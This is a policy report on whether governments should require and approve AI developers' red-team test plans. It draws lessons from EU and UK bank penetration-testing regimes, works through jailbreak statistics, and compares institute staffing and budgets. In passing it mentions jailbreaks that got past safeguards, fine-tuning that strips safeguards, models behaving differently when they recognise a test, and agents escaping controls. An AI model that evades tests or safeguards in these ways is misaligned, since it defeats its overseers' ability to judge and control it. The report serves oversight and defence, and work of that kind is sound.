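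Gottheimer argues more broadly against relying on developers' consent. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), published by his office, he said that the order's voluntary nature "lacks real teeth". He credited responsible companies with working with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but warned that nobody could trust this to remain the norm. His argument is persuasive about access, since a company that refuses a voluntary test is likely to be one whose model most needs testing. It doesn't answer the objections about secrecy or modifications, which would remain even if every developer cooperated willingly.

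### Whether Congress will override the states

The bill was before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees in mid-November, and there was no sign that either had voted on it by early December. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse, and Gottheimer and Lawler would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A president who rejects mandatory review could still veto the bill.

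A federal law could override, or pre-empt, the state laws and give the industry a single set of rules. Congress has struggled to agree on this. The Senate rejected an earlier attempt by 99 votes to 1, according to Tech Times. The Great American AI Act would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

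Its authors then split the draft into 11 bills for different committees (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. *Congress moves at tech pace* says that the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption is narrower, covering transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but that the sponsor's summary still lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws it would displace. It adds that the bill drops the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. This would be a poor exchange for red teaming in one respect, because the new federal reviewers could judge whether a test was adequate, but a tester who reported that her company had lied to them would have less protection.

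Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only state laws that are less strict. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Under her version, if Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply. Audit requirements would be harder to compare. If one law required an annual audit of whether a company's tests were adequate, and the other required a twice-yearly audit of whether the company followed its own plan, the courts would probably have to decide which was stricter.

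*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Senate negotiators have considered a September draft that would override state AI laws but let the federal government block the release of unsafe models. The bill that Mehr News Agency describes would limit that power more. Commerce would have to ask a judge to halt a model, and could do so only for an imminent and foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or injury to more than 50 people.

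Trump has tried to limit state laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the creation of an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal money from some states, according to Mills. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law in October. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, developers will have to follow New York's rules from January and prepare for their first Illinois audits a year later.

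## Finance: regulators who require red team tests and check the plans

European financial regulators require firms to undergo red team tests. They also approve the plans before the attacks begin. No AI law yet does this. Hired specialists imitate criminals or foreign intelligence services and try to break into a bank's working systems, while most of the bank's staff don't know about the test. Regulators call this threat-led penetration testing. British authorities have used it since 2014, and an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has required it of the most important financial firms since January 2025.

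### From a British scheme to an EU law

The Bank of England developed its scheme, CBEST, with the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and CREST, a membership body for cyber security companies. Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework* described it as the first initiative of its type led by a central bank. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulators regularly agree on a list of firms to test. They can also ask for a test after an incident, and a firm can volunteer for one. The letter that starts the process is formally a request, but it comes from the firm's supervisors, so a bank would need a very good reason to refuse.

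CBEST already included some design review. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the regulator picks the business services to test, the firm proposes the computer systems that support them, and they agree on what the attackers should try to achieve.

In May 2018, the European Central Bank (ECB) published a common framework for the EU called TIBER-EU, short for threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming. National authorities could adopt it and write their own versions, such as Germany's TIBER-DE, but the framework had no legal force.

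DORA, which the EU adopted in December 2022 and which has applied since 17 January 2025, turned guidance into a legal duty. Selected firms must now undergo a red team test at least every three years. The legislators required the detailed rules to follow the existing TIBER-EU framework. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that they wanted to avoid a different approach in each country and treat firms equally. Under a voluntary framework, a bank that paid for a demanding test could not be sure that its competitors in other countries faced one too.

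The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed, binding rules for firms. TIBER-EU, a framework the ECB revised to match those rules, is not binding but explains how to follow them. A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER-EU* reports the ECB's view that running a test from the legal standards without the framework would be challenging.

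European authorities could try out TIBER-EU for more than six years before DORA applied, while Biden's executive order gave NIST 270 days to write its guidance.

### Choosing the bank and approving the scope

Under the Commission's rules, firms that normally have to undergo a test include banks that regulators have classed as systemically important, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years, and the largest stock exchanges and insurers. The authority can exempt a firm if its risks don't justify a test, and can require tests of other kinds of firm whose risks are high enough to justify one.

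The ECB is the authority for the largest banks, which EU law calls "significant". National bodies are responsible for most other firms. For example, the Maltese MFSA's *TIBER-MT and DORA TLPT-MT National Implementation Document* (2025) excludes banks that fall under the ECB.

Each test has a test manager from the authority and at least one alternate. The ECB has a specialist team in its inspections department for this work, and can also assign a test to a national team. Test managers need enough skill to challenge what the testers propose. The Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same firm during the test, partly so that the firm treats it as a chance to learn.

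Suppose the ECB selects a large bank that processes payments in several countries for a red team test. The bank appoints a small control team, which runs the test and keeps it secret from everyone else, including the security staff who defend the bank's network (the "blue team"). The bank sends the test managers a project plan within three months of the ECB's letter and a scope document within six months. Its board must approve the scope document before it is sent.

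The scope document lists every critical function of the bank and gives a reason for each one left out of the test. If the bank left out its payment system because an upgrade was due, the test managers would see both the omission and the reason for it. The test managers consult the bank's regular supervisors and approve the scope only if it allows an "appropriate and effective" test.

The bank hires and pays the testers, but it must first show the authority their qualifications, and it can't sign the contract if the authority thinks they fall short. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years of experience in this kind of testing and at least two other members with two years each. Together they must have worked on at least five earlier assignments. The largest banks can't use their own employees as testers, and other firms that do must bring in outsiders for every third test.

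### Turning intelligence into a plan

A separate group of outside specialists, the threat intelligence provider, usually spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and how. The specialists look for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, and details that employees have posted online that could help an attacker. They then propose scenarios, and the leader of the bank's control team picks at least three, taking the test managers' views into account.

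The scenarios must include an attack that interrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information. At most one scenario may go beyond known threats to explore what attackers might do in future. The test managers must approve the intelligence report before the testers can write their plan.

At the payments bank, one scenario might involve a criminal group that wants to send itself money. The testers' plan would describe the group's aims and each expected step, perhaps starting with a deceptive email to a software supplier and ending at the payment system. It would also define a "flag", an objective for the testers, such as gaining the ability to create a payment order without sending it. The plan also lists the techniques the testers may not use, the schedule, and the help the bank will give them if they get stuck.

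The testers discuss the plan with the test managers, and both the authority and the control team must approve it before the attacks begin. Together, the documents approved by this point, the rules on testers and the minimum test length determine all seven parts of a red team design.

### Twelve weeks of attacks

The attacks last at least 12 weeks and take place on the bank's live systems. The testers report weekly to the control team and the test managers. If they haven't got into the network after a month, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an ordinary employee's login, so they can spend the remaining time finding out what an intruder could do inside. AI red teamers get similar help when a developer gives them a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

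The plan can change during the test if the control team's leader and the test managers agree. This matters because testers learn as they go, as the Japanese institute's sample exercise showed.

If a member of the blue team notices the attack, the control team must propose a way to continue in secret, and the test managers must approve it. If the test threatens to do real damage, the leader of the control team can suspend it. As a last resort, and with the authority's prior consent, the testers can continue by working with the blue team.

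### Replay, repairs and attestation

When the attacks end, the bank tells its defenders, the blue team, about the test. The testers then have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attacks, the blue team must write its own report and go through the attack step by step with the testers. They might discover, for example, that an alarm went off in the second week but somebody dismissed it as a software fault. The two teams also work together on questions the testers had no time to explore.

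The test managers check that both reports contain the required information. The bank then has eight weeks to send a summary, which the test managers must approve, and a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan gives the cause, the proposed repair and its expected date, the people responsible, and the risk of doing nothing. Different staff, who supervise the bank year-round, then assess the results and the plan and follow up on the repairs.

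After the test, the authority issues an attestation that it met the legal requirements, not that the bank is secure. A bank whose testers reached every flag can still receive one. If the test breaks the rules and the bank doesn't correct this, the ECB can end the test and require another, or refuse the attestation. A bank therefore faces consequences from its test managers for testing badly, not for having weaknesses. Biden's reporting duty, by contrast, gave AI developers a reason to test less thoroughly.

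### What the tests find

British regulators publish what they learn each year without naming the firms. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments and reports 469 successful tactics, about 36 per firm. The testers mostly imitated skilled attackers, such as foreign states, organised criminals and malicious insiders, but many of the weaknesses they exploited were basic. Firms had failed to install security updates, let staff keep passwords in spreadsheets, and given accounts more access than they needed. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was contacting them.

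In the same round, firms rated their own threat intelligence work above target in every area. The ratings covered a narrower subject than the attacks did, but a supervisor who had only the ratings would have found little to worry about.

The figure of 469 is hard to interpret. It isn't a count of break-ins, because one attack can involve many tactics, and there is no count of failed tactics to compare it with. The regulators also chose most of the firms, so those firms may be more or less secure than the rest of the industry.

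The same basic weaknesses keep appearing in the tests. In its *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023), the Bank of England said that its findings "again" showed the importance of basic security practices. Firms may be repairing specific faults without changing the habits that caused them, or different firms may be making the same mistakes each year. A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called the tests "limited point in time assessments" and wanted firms to combine them with their own continuous testing. That seems right, since a bank may undergo the test only once in three years.

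The published findings are good evidence that outside attackers find weaknesses that firms have left open, but much weaker evidence that requiring tests makes successful real attacks rarer. It is also too early to judge the compulsory EU tests. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025) dates the ECB's guide for large banks to 21 November 2025, so a bank that started its test then could still have been working on repairs a year later.

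### The price and the supply of testers

The tested firm pays for the testers and the threat intelligence. Neither the ECB's guide for large banks nor the Commission's rules give a typical price. If the smallest team the rules allow, three people, worked full time for the minimum 12 weeks, it would spend 1,440 hours on the attacks, nearly ten times as long as biosecurity experts spent on Claude. That total excludes the intelligence work and the time spent by the bank's control team and the authority's test managers.

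A British test takes nine to 12 months on average. The Bank of England suggests about six weeks for setting it up, ten for gathering intelligence, 14 for the attacks and four for closing it. It warns that the timetable depends partly on when accredited companies are available.

The Bank accredits these companies itself, and firms can't use any others for CBEST. It strongly encourages firms to change provider between tests, because new testers bring different techniques and because it doesn't want the industry to rely too heavily on one company. Regulators will ask firms that keep the same provider to explain why. Demand for testing may grow, since in 2024 the regulators introduced a companion scheme, STAR-FS, for a wider range of firms.

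In exceptional circumstances, EU rules let a financial firm that can't find fully qualified testers hire less qualified ones if it records how it will deal with the extra risk. The authority can block the contract if it thinks the exception doesn't apply, but the test still has to take place. The EU's Code of Practice for AI is more lenient and lets a developer that can't find qualified testers skip external testing.

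### What AI regulators could copy

The most useful part of the system is approval in stages, because a mistake in the design of a red team test is easy to correct before testing starts. An AI regulator could first approve the threat, such as a biology graduate with a month to spare, then the model version and the testers, and finally the plan. If the developer chose testers who knew no biology, the regulator would object at the second stage.

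Approving a plan in advance would also let officials check whether the test is safe. Banks must assess what an attack on their live systems could damage, and revise their precautions if the authority finds them inadequate. A similar check might have caught the open internet connection that led to the breaches by Anthropic's agents.

Some of the rules on testers would carry over to AI too. A regulator can ask any red team for references, insurance and proof that it has no conflict of interest. It would be harder to demand five earlier assignments from people who test whether an AI agent will escape its controls, because few such assignments have taken place. A regulator could accept experience in related fields at first and raise the requirement as more people gained experience with AI.

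Finance also handles secrets sensibly. Everyone refers to the test by a code name, and firms remove technical details that the regulators don't need, such as the names of their systems, from reports before handing them over. The regulators then publish the lessons for the whole industry. CAISSI, which has stopped publishing the evidence from its tests, could similarly report how many models it attacked and which kinds of safeguard failed, without naming a model or describing a working attack.

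Financial authorities employ both test managers and supervisors, and mostly keep them apart until the test is over. The supervisors eventually see the results, but a bank can discuss its plan with officials who aren't also inspecting the rest of its business. This separation is relevant to the argument that developers will show less to an inspector than to an adviser. An AI regulator could have an institute's staff oversee the test and leave penalties to others.

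### Where the comparison breaks down

Banks know a lot about their attackers because criminals and hostile states have targeted them for years. The Bank of England can sort the attackers' methods using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques. Banks also know what they have to protect. A developer testing whether its model would help someone make a pathogen knows far less, and has to guess who the attacker would be and which steps the model would make easier. DORA allows at most one speculative scenario in each test, but a red team exercise on biological weapons or on an AI agent that escapes human control might consist almost entirely of such scenarios.

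Success is also easier to define when testing a bank, because testers either gain the ability to create a payment order or they don't. By contrast, Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June 2026 about whether the Fable 5 jailbreak was a serious failure. A regulator that approved AI red team plans would have to settle such questions in advance, and it might settle them badly because AI red teaming methods are much newer than those used in finance.

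Banks and AI developers also differ in what they can repair. A bank can install a missing update or stop its staff from keeping passwords in spreadsheets, though the published findings suggest that many firms are slow to do so. Nobody knows how to make a language model resist every jailbreak, so an AI developer could often promise only to make an attack take more work. The regulator would then have to decide how much more work was enough, a judgement that DORA's test managers don't have to make when they decide whether a test met the rules.

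Secrecy is another difficulty. The Commission doesn't want the defenders to know about a test in advance, because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual. A bank can keep the test from them by telling only a few senior people. An AI model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, but a developer can't keep the test from the model this way because the model receives the test as input.

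Financial authorities also added these tests to existing supervision. When the ECB approves the scope of a bank's test, it can consult people who have followed the bank's business and computer systems for years. AI institutes have begun to build similar knowledge of developers, mostly by testing individual models, but they would need many more staff to review every developer's plans.

The biggest difference is speed. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 exactly 12 weeks after Mythos 5. DORA requires at least 12 weeks of red team attacks, so a team that started on the day Mythos 5 launched would have finished, at the earliest, on the day its successor came out. A bank also stays open during its test, so the year of preparation, attacks and repairs doesn't delay a product. A similar test before the release of an AI model could delay the release by months.

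A regulator could avoid this by approving a developer's testing programme once a year instead of a new plan for every model. It would approve the threats, the testers and the success criteria, and the developer would run a shorter exercise before each release. The approval would have to lapse if a new model could do something the programme did not cover, such as gaining internet access on its own. The developer would probably notice this first, so the regulator would need to require developers to report such changes before release.

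## What an institute needs in order to review a red team design

If a regulator approved AI developers' testing plans the way financial authorities approve a bank's, it would need people who can tell a good plan from a poor one. Reviewing plans takes far fewer staff than testing models. By a rough estimate, eight full-time reviewers could read the plans for every major release in a year. Finding eight people with the right knowledge, and letting them say what they think, is harder than paying them.

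### A hundred attempts without a success

Suppose a developer claims that fewer than one in a hundred attempts to bypass its chatbot's safeguards will produce a workable protocol for a pathogen. To support the claim, it has five biology graduates make 20 attempts each, and all 100 fail.

A reviewer can check the arithmetic in a minute. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, p, the chance that all 100 fail is (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, all 100 attempts would still fail 37% of the time. The developer needs about 300 attempts without a success to support its claim. (A handy approximation for the upper bound is three divided by the number of failed attempts.)

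A single success would raise the requirement to about 470 attempts. The developer might prefer to repair the weakness and start again, which is fair if the count restarts at zero, because the earlier attempts were against a different system. The reviewer should ask the developer to set the number of attempts in advance and log them all, including abandoned ones.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. A graduate who has thought of one cover story may reword it 20 times, and a filter that catches the first version will probably catch the rest. In the worst case, the 100 attempts amount to only five, and the upper bound rises from 3% to 45%. The right bound is somewhere in between, and the reviewer would have to read the transcripts to judge where. Thirty testers who each tried ten different methods would provide much better evidence than five testers who each reworded one idea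 60 times, although both plans include 300 attempts.

The reviewer also has to ask what counts as an attempt and as a success. An attempt could be one message or a week of conversation. If success requires a complete protocol in a single answer, the testers will fail even if the chatbot gives them all of it in ten harmless-looking pieces. Only someone who knows biology is likely to notice that this criterion is too strict.

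It would help to include a version of the chatbot with a known weakness, without telling the testers which version they are attacking. If they miss that weakness, their failure to find one in the real product is poor evidence that it is safe.

Plans for testing agents are harder to review. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. The reviewer therefore has to check that the developer will record every step and that somebody will read the record. Reading it can be slow. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that evaluators have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether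 it failed a task because the question was flawed.

### Attackers who adapt

Even 300 independent failed attempts would understate the risk, because the 1% bound applies only to attempts like the ones the testers made. Real attackers drop what fails, build on what nearly works and copy methods others have posted online. An attacker's chance of success may be tiny on the first day and substantial after a month of practice, so the average success rate over a short exercise is a poor guide to the risk.

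Attackers can also try more often. If the success rate stayed at 0.5%, well within the developer's claim, 500 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. An attacker who wants one protocol needs only one success, and anyone who learns the method can repeat it. Outsiders found the Fable 5 jailbreak in three days, after thousands of hours of testing had missed it.

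A good plan therefore measures effort as well as the success rate, as AISI did when it compared models' safeguards. The plan records how many hours the testers needed for their first success or, if they had none, whether they were getting closer. More near misses in the last ten hours than in the first ten would be a reason to extend the exercise.

The plan should also specify whether the developer will close testers' accounts after suspicious requests. If it closes real users' accounts after ten such requests, an attacker needs 50 accounts to make 500 attempts. That rule gives useful protection, which a test can't measure if the testers are exempt.

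### How many reviewers

Nobody has run such a review for frontier models on a large scale, so any estimate of the workload depends on assumptions. If 20 models a year need review, and each review takes four people 21 working days (about the 30 calendar days in the American AI Security Act), the reviews would take 20 × 4 × 21 = 1,680 person-days a year. At 220 working days per person, that is about 7.6 full-time staff.

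An average of 7.6 staff is only enough for reading plans and questioning developers, with no time for testing models. That many people can staff fewer than two reviews at once, and the institute would need 20 reviewers if five developers submitted models in the same month. If the law also covered modified versions and this doubled the number of reviews, the average would rise to about 15 staff.

The need for specialists makes staffing even tighter. If a review needs one specialist each in biology, cyberattacks, safeguards and statistics, the institute has fewer than two people in each field. If one biology specialist resigned, its capacity to review biological tests would fall by roughly half.

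Reviewers would cost little. IFP estimates the full annual cost of a technical post at CAISI at about $350,000, based on a salary of $195,200, so 7.6 reviewers would cost about $2.7 million a year.

Testing models takes many more people than reviewing a design. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 says that AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models. These staff also do research, so the figures don't show how many people it takes to test a model. Still, AISI's size suggests that an institute needs dozens of specialists to check developers' results as well as their plans.

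### What the institutes have

CAISI receives $10 million a year, which AP puts at about one-eighth of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) budget. AISI gives its own funding as £66 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, puts AISI's funding at "almost six times" CAISI's because it counts $15 million for CAISI this year. The extra $5 million is half of a two-year government loan. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

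Dagens PS' *EU blir världens AI-polis* estimates that about 35 people in the AI Office's safety unit supervise the most capable models, while the Commission counts more than 40. Few figures are available for Japan, but The Nation's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* reports that a Cabinet plan of July 2026 called for the government to "substantially expand" its institute's capabilities.

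| | AISI | CAISSI | AI Office | Japan AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (2025–26) | Under a third of AISI's total (July 2026) | Over 40 in the safety unit, out of more than 140 (June 2026) | No 2026 figure appears to be public |
| Annual budget | £66 million (June 2026) | $10 million (November 2026), plus about $5 million from a loan (fiscal 2026) | No separate figure for the safety unit appears to be public | No 2026 figure appears to be public |
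| Computing | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion (June 2026) | Anthropic has promised computing power for research (June 2026) | Can demand access to the computers that run a model (August 2026) | No 2026 figure appears to be public |
| Clearances and secret knowledge | Some staff come from the national security community (June 2026) | Employs only US citizens (September 2026); can test in classified settings | The EU has no equivalent of the NSA to advise it | Government wants closer work with foreign agencies (July 2026) |
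| Access to models | By agreement; interrupted for 17 days in autumn 2026 | By agreement | By legal order since August 2026 | Government seeks early access through cooperation (July 2026) |
| Independence | Part of a ministry; relies on developers' goodwill | Part of NIST; the White House has asked staff to report informally (November 2026) | Part of the Commission, which also handles trade disputes with the US | Supports public and private initiatives; not a regulator |

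Eight reviewers would take up more than a quarter of CAISSI's $10 million budget. At IFP's price per post, the whole budget would pay for about 28 technical staff and no computing, and its staff already test models and write guidance. At the same price, eight reviewers would cost about 3% of AISI's budget. At the AI Office, which has the strongest legal powers, they would make up about a fifth of the safety unit.

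CAISI may soon get more money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the institute's funding had stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years. Obernolte's bill would raise it to $20 million, though he thought the institute would eventually need closer to $100 million. IFP estimates that a limited version of the institute would cost $26 million a year, and one able to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. IFP allows surprisingly little for computing, about $5.7 million of the $84 million by its formula. The White House has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but it prepared the request before the release of Mythos.

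The AI Office is growing too. Its safety unit and its unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people in August, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts to become available across the two in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Reviewing red team plans alone doesn't require that many people, but such numbers make more sense if the Office also tests many models itself and has to defend its decisions in court.

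Some evidence suggests that the difference in resources affects what the institutes find. Transformer points out that the accounts OpenAI published of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. But companies choose what to include in these documents and may have to leave out classified findings.

### What a larger budget would not buy

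A government can increase an institute's budget faster than it can train a biosecurity specialist. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with other agencies, such as the Department of Energy. CAISSI has its own chemistry and biology team, but none of the institute's six teams was hiring on 30 September, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office's safety staff mostly have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Those backgrounds are much more useful for judging a test of hacking skills than for judging the five biology graduates.

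Classified information is even harder to obtain. A reviewer who doesn't know which techniques a foreign intelligence service uses could approve a cyber test that omits the most important one. Even a reviewer with that information may be unable to tell the developer why the plan is inadequate. One solution is to give security clearances to a few of the developer's staff. CAISI's citizenship rule makes it easier to get clearances for its own staff but excludes many of the world's AI researchers.

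Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the institute to attract them for "tours of duty" of a few years in government. This would bring in people who know how developers currently work, but someone who hopes to join a developer in two years may hesitate to reject its plan now. A government could require a waiting period before such a move, but this would deter some recruits.

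European pay scales cause similar trouble. Dagens PS reports that they slow the AI Office's recruitment, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. AISI has done better, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical people into government for less than companies pay. The work probably helps, since few other jobs offer access to unreleased models and so much computing power. If that is right, the loss of access in September threatened AISI's recruitment as well as its tests.

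An institute also needs freedom to publish, which a budget doesn't guarantee. The reported ban on publishing CAISI's test findings, which prompted Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to two White House officials, would seriously handicap a design reviewer. If an institute rejected the plan with 100 attempts and could publish its reasons without naming the company, other developers would know to plan for more. Without publication, each developer would have to learn the standard separately, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the institute applied it consistently.

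### Private auditors

Governments could leave much of this work to private auditors. Brundage and colleagues argue for this partly so that the public doesn't depend entirely on governments having enough experts and moving quickly enough. Auditors who work for several developers can also compare them and pass on good practices.

Their proposal sorts audits into four levels of assurance. At the first and lowest, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mostly about a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the whole company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the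 leading developers. They say the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

For the exercise with the five graduates, a first-level auditor might read the company's report and see that 100 attempts can't support a claim of under 1%. A second-level auditor might also read the transcripts, interview the graduates, and discover that each had only one idea. The second-level audit is close to the review a state institute would do. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the company's. They want an audit's findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, so the company couldn't keep citing the 100 attempts after it had replaced the filter.

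The main difficulty is that the audited company usually pays the auditor. An auditor who rejects the plan may lose the client to a competitor who would accept it. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Disclosure would warn readers about the conflict of interest without removing it. A levy on developers would do more to remove it, if a public body used the money to hire auditors and decided which company each would audit.

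They also want a body that oversees the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. It could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Such a body would still need people who understand red team design, but fewer of them. If two officials spent five days checking each of 20 audits a year, the work would take 200 person-days, less than one full-time post.

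That would be a large saving compared with 7.6 posts, but only if there are enough good auditors. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's staff. Auditing firms would recruit from the same small group as the institutes and could probably pay more. Private auditing would also need legal backing to replace a state review, because companies can now drop an evaluator they dislike. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that already evaluate models or might sell audits, such as Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they know the work well but also have an interest in governments requiring it.

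Britain could begin by accrediting these firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the requirements for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service then certify firms that meet them. The certificate would show buyers that a firm is competent, but someone would still have to read the plan for a particular test to judge whether that test was any good.

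### Research centres and other institutes

The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres as assessors, which would avoid the problem of developers paying their assessors. The centres could examine red team plans as well as models, using intelligence that a private auditor couldn't see. But if a centre took ten of the 21 working days, the officials would have only 11 left to question its conclusions and get answers from the developer. The centres that the Federation names have experience in AI and cybersecurity, so the government might have to look elsewhere for biologists, perhaps to the Department of Energy.

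Institutes could also share the work. Several, including the American one, already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for coordinated evaluations that produce evidence others can compare and review. Institutes could extend this approach to design review by agreeing on a standard form for red team plans and dividing the specialist work. British experts might review the biological part of a plan and American experts the cyber part, so that neither institute had to employ two of every kind of specialist.

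Japan would gain a lot from such an arrangement. CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks* reports that the Japanese government wants to get early access to new models by cooperating with foreign agencies and developers. In return, Japan's institute could share its practical experience of testing whole products.

The main obstacle is that governments don't fully trust each other with frontier models. An American reviewer can't discuss a classified threat with a foreign colleague who lacks clearance, and a developer may not want a British adviser to pass its plan to the AI Office, which could fine it. The AI Office would also have to reach its own conclusions before imposing a fine, however good the British review was. AISI lost access in September, so a country that relied on another's review would have to plan for losing that review at short notice.

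## Arguments for and against a mandate

A law on red teaming could require developers simply to red team, to disclose the design of each exercise, to follow a set method, or to get the state's approval for their plan before testing starts. A company that had five generalists test its chatbot for an afternoon could meet the first two requirements by describing the exercise honestly. It would fail the third if the set method called for biologists, and under the fourth, an official could reject the plan.

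*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores countries' policies on a five-step scale, from no mention of red teaming to comprehensive requirements with specific methods and scenarios. Each step up the scale requires more detail, and the scale does not cover state approval. But several of the best objections to a mandate concern detailed requirements, so an argument that succeeds against one kind of law may not apply to another.

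### Developers who decline

Representative Josh Gottheimer, whose bill would have the NSA review models before release, said in November that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, according to MeriTalk. One argument for a mandate is that the companies that volunteer are probably the careful ones. At the 2024 Seoul summit, for example, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, their policies for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, but Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the pledge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

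The best reply to the case for a mandate is that the companies with the most capable models already cooperate voluntarily. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the British minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July that AISI already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. If only the most capable models can do serious harm, voluntary tests cover most of the danger.

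That reply is weaker for models whose weights anyone can download. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) cites research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples broke a model's safeguards. A developer that publishes the weights without testing the model can't take them back. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026), Mistral complained that a safety index penalised open models like its own, because the businesses that use such models decide how to fine-tune and deploy them. This is a fair reason to judge Mistral's safeguards differently, but not to skip testing what the model can do without safeguards.

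A mandate that only required red teaming would stop companies from refusing to do it, at least if they want to sell in the country that imposes it, but it wouldn't make anyone test well.

### The cost of being careful

A company that spends two months on a biosecurity exercise launches later than a rival that spends an afternoon, so competition discourages thorough testing. Some companies' own policies allow for this pressure. Stelling and colleagues show that Google DeepMind's third framework lets it consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding on a release. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones got ahead. If companies set their standards by comparison with each other, one company lowering its standards gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

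The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends this flexibility by arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. That is true while the thresholds are voluntary, but it is also a good argument for a common rule. EU legislators made bank testing compulsory partly so that firms in different countries would face the same demands.

A common rule keeps careful companies from losing out to rivals only if it covers the quality of red teaming. If the law requires only that red teaming happen, a company that spends two months on it still competes with a rival that spends an afternoon. The competition argument therefore supports a set method or state approval much more than a simple duty to red team.

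### Access that can disappear

Voluntary access lasts only as long as everyone involved allows it. In September, the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report in October that the US government had dropped its objection. Defenders of the voluntary system can point out that the interruption was short, and that a British statute could not have compelled the US government to allow access.

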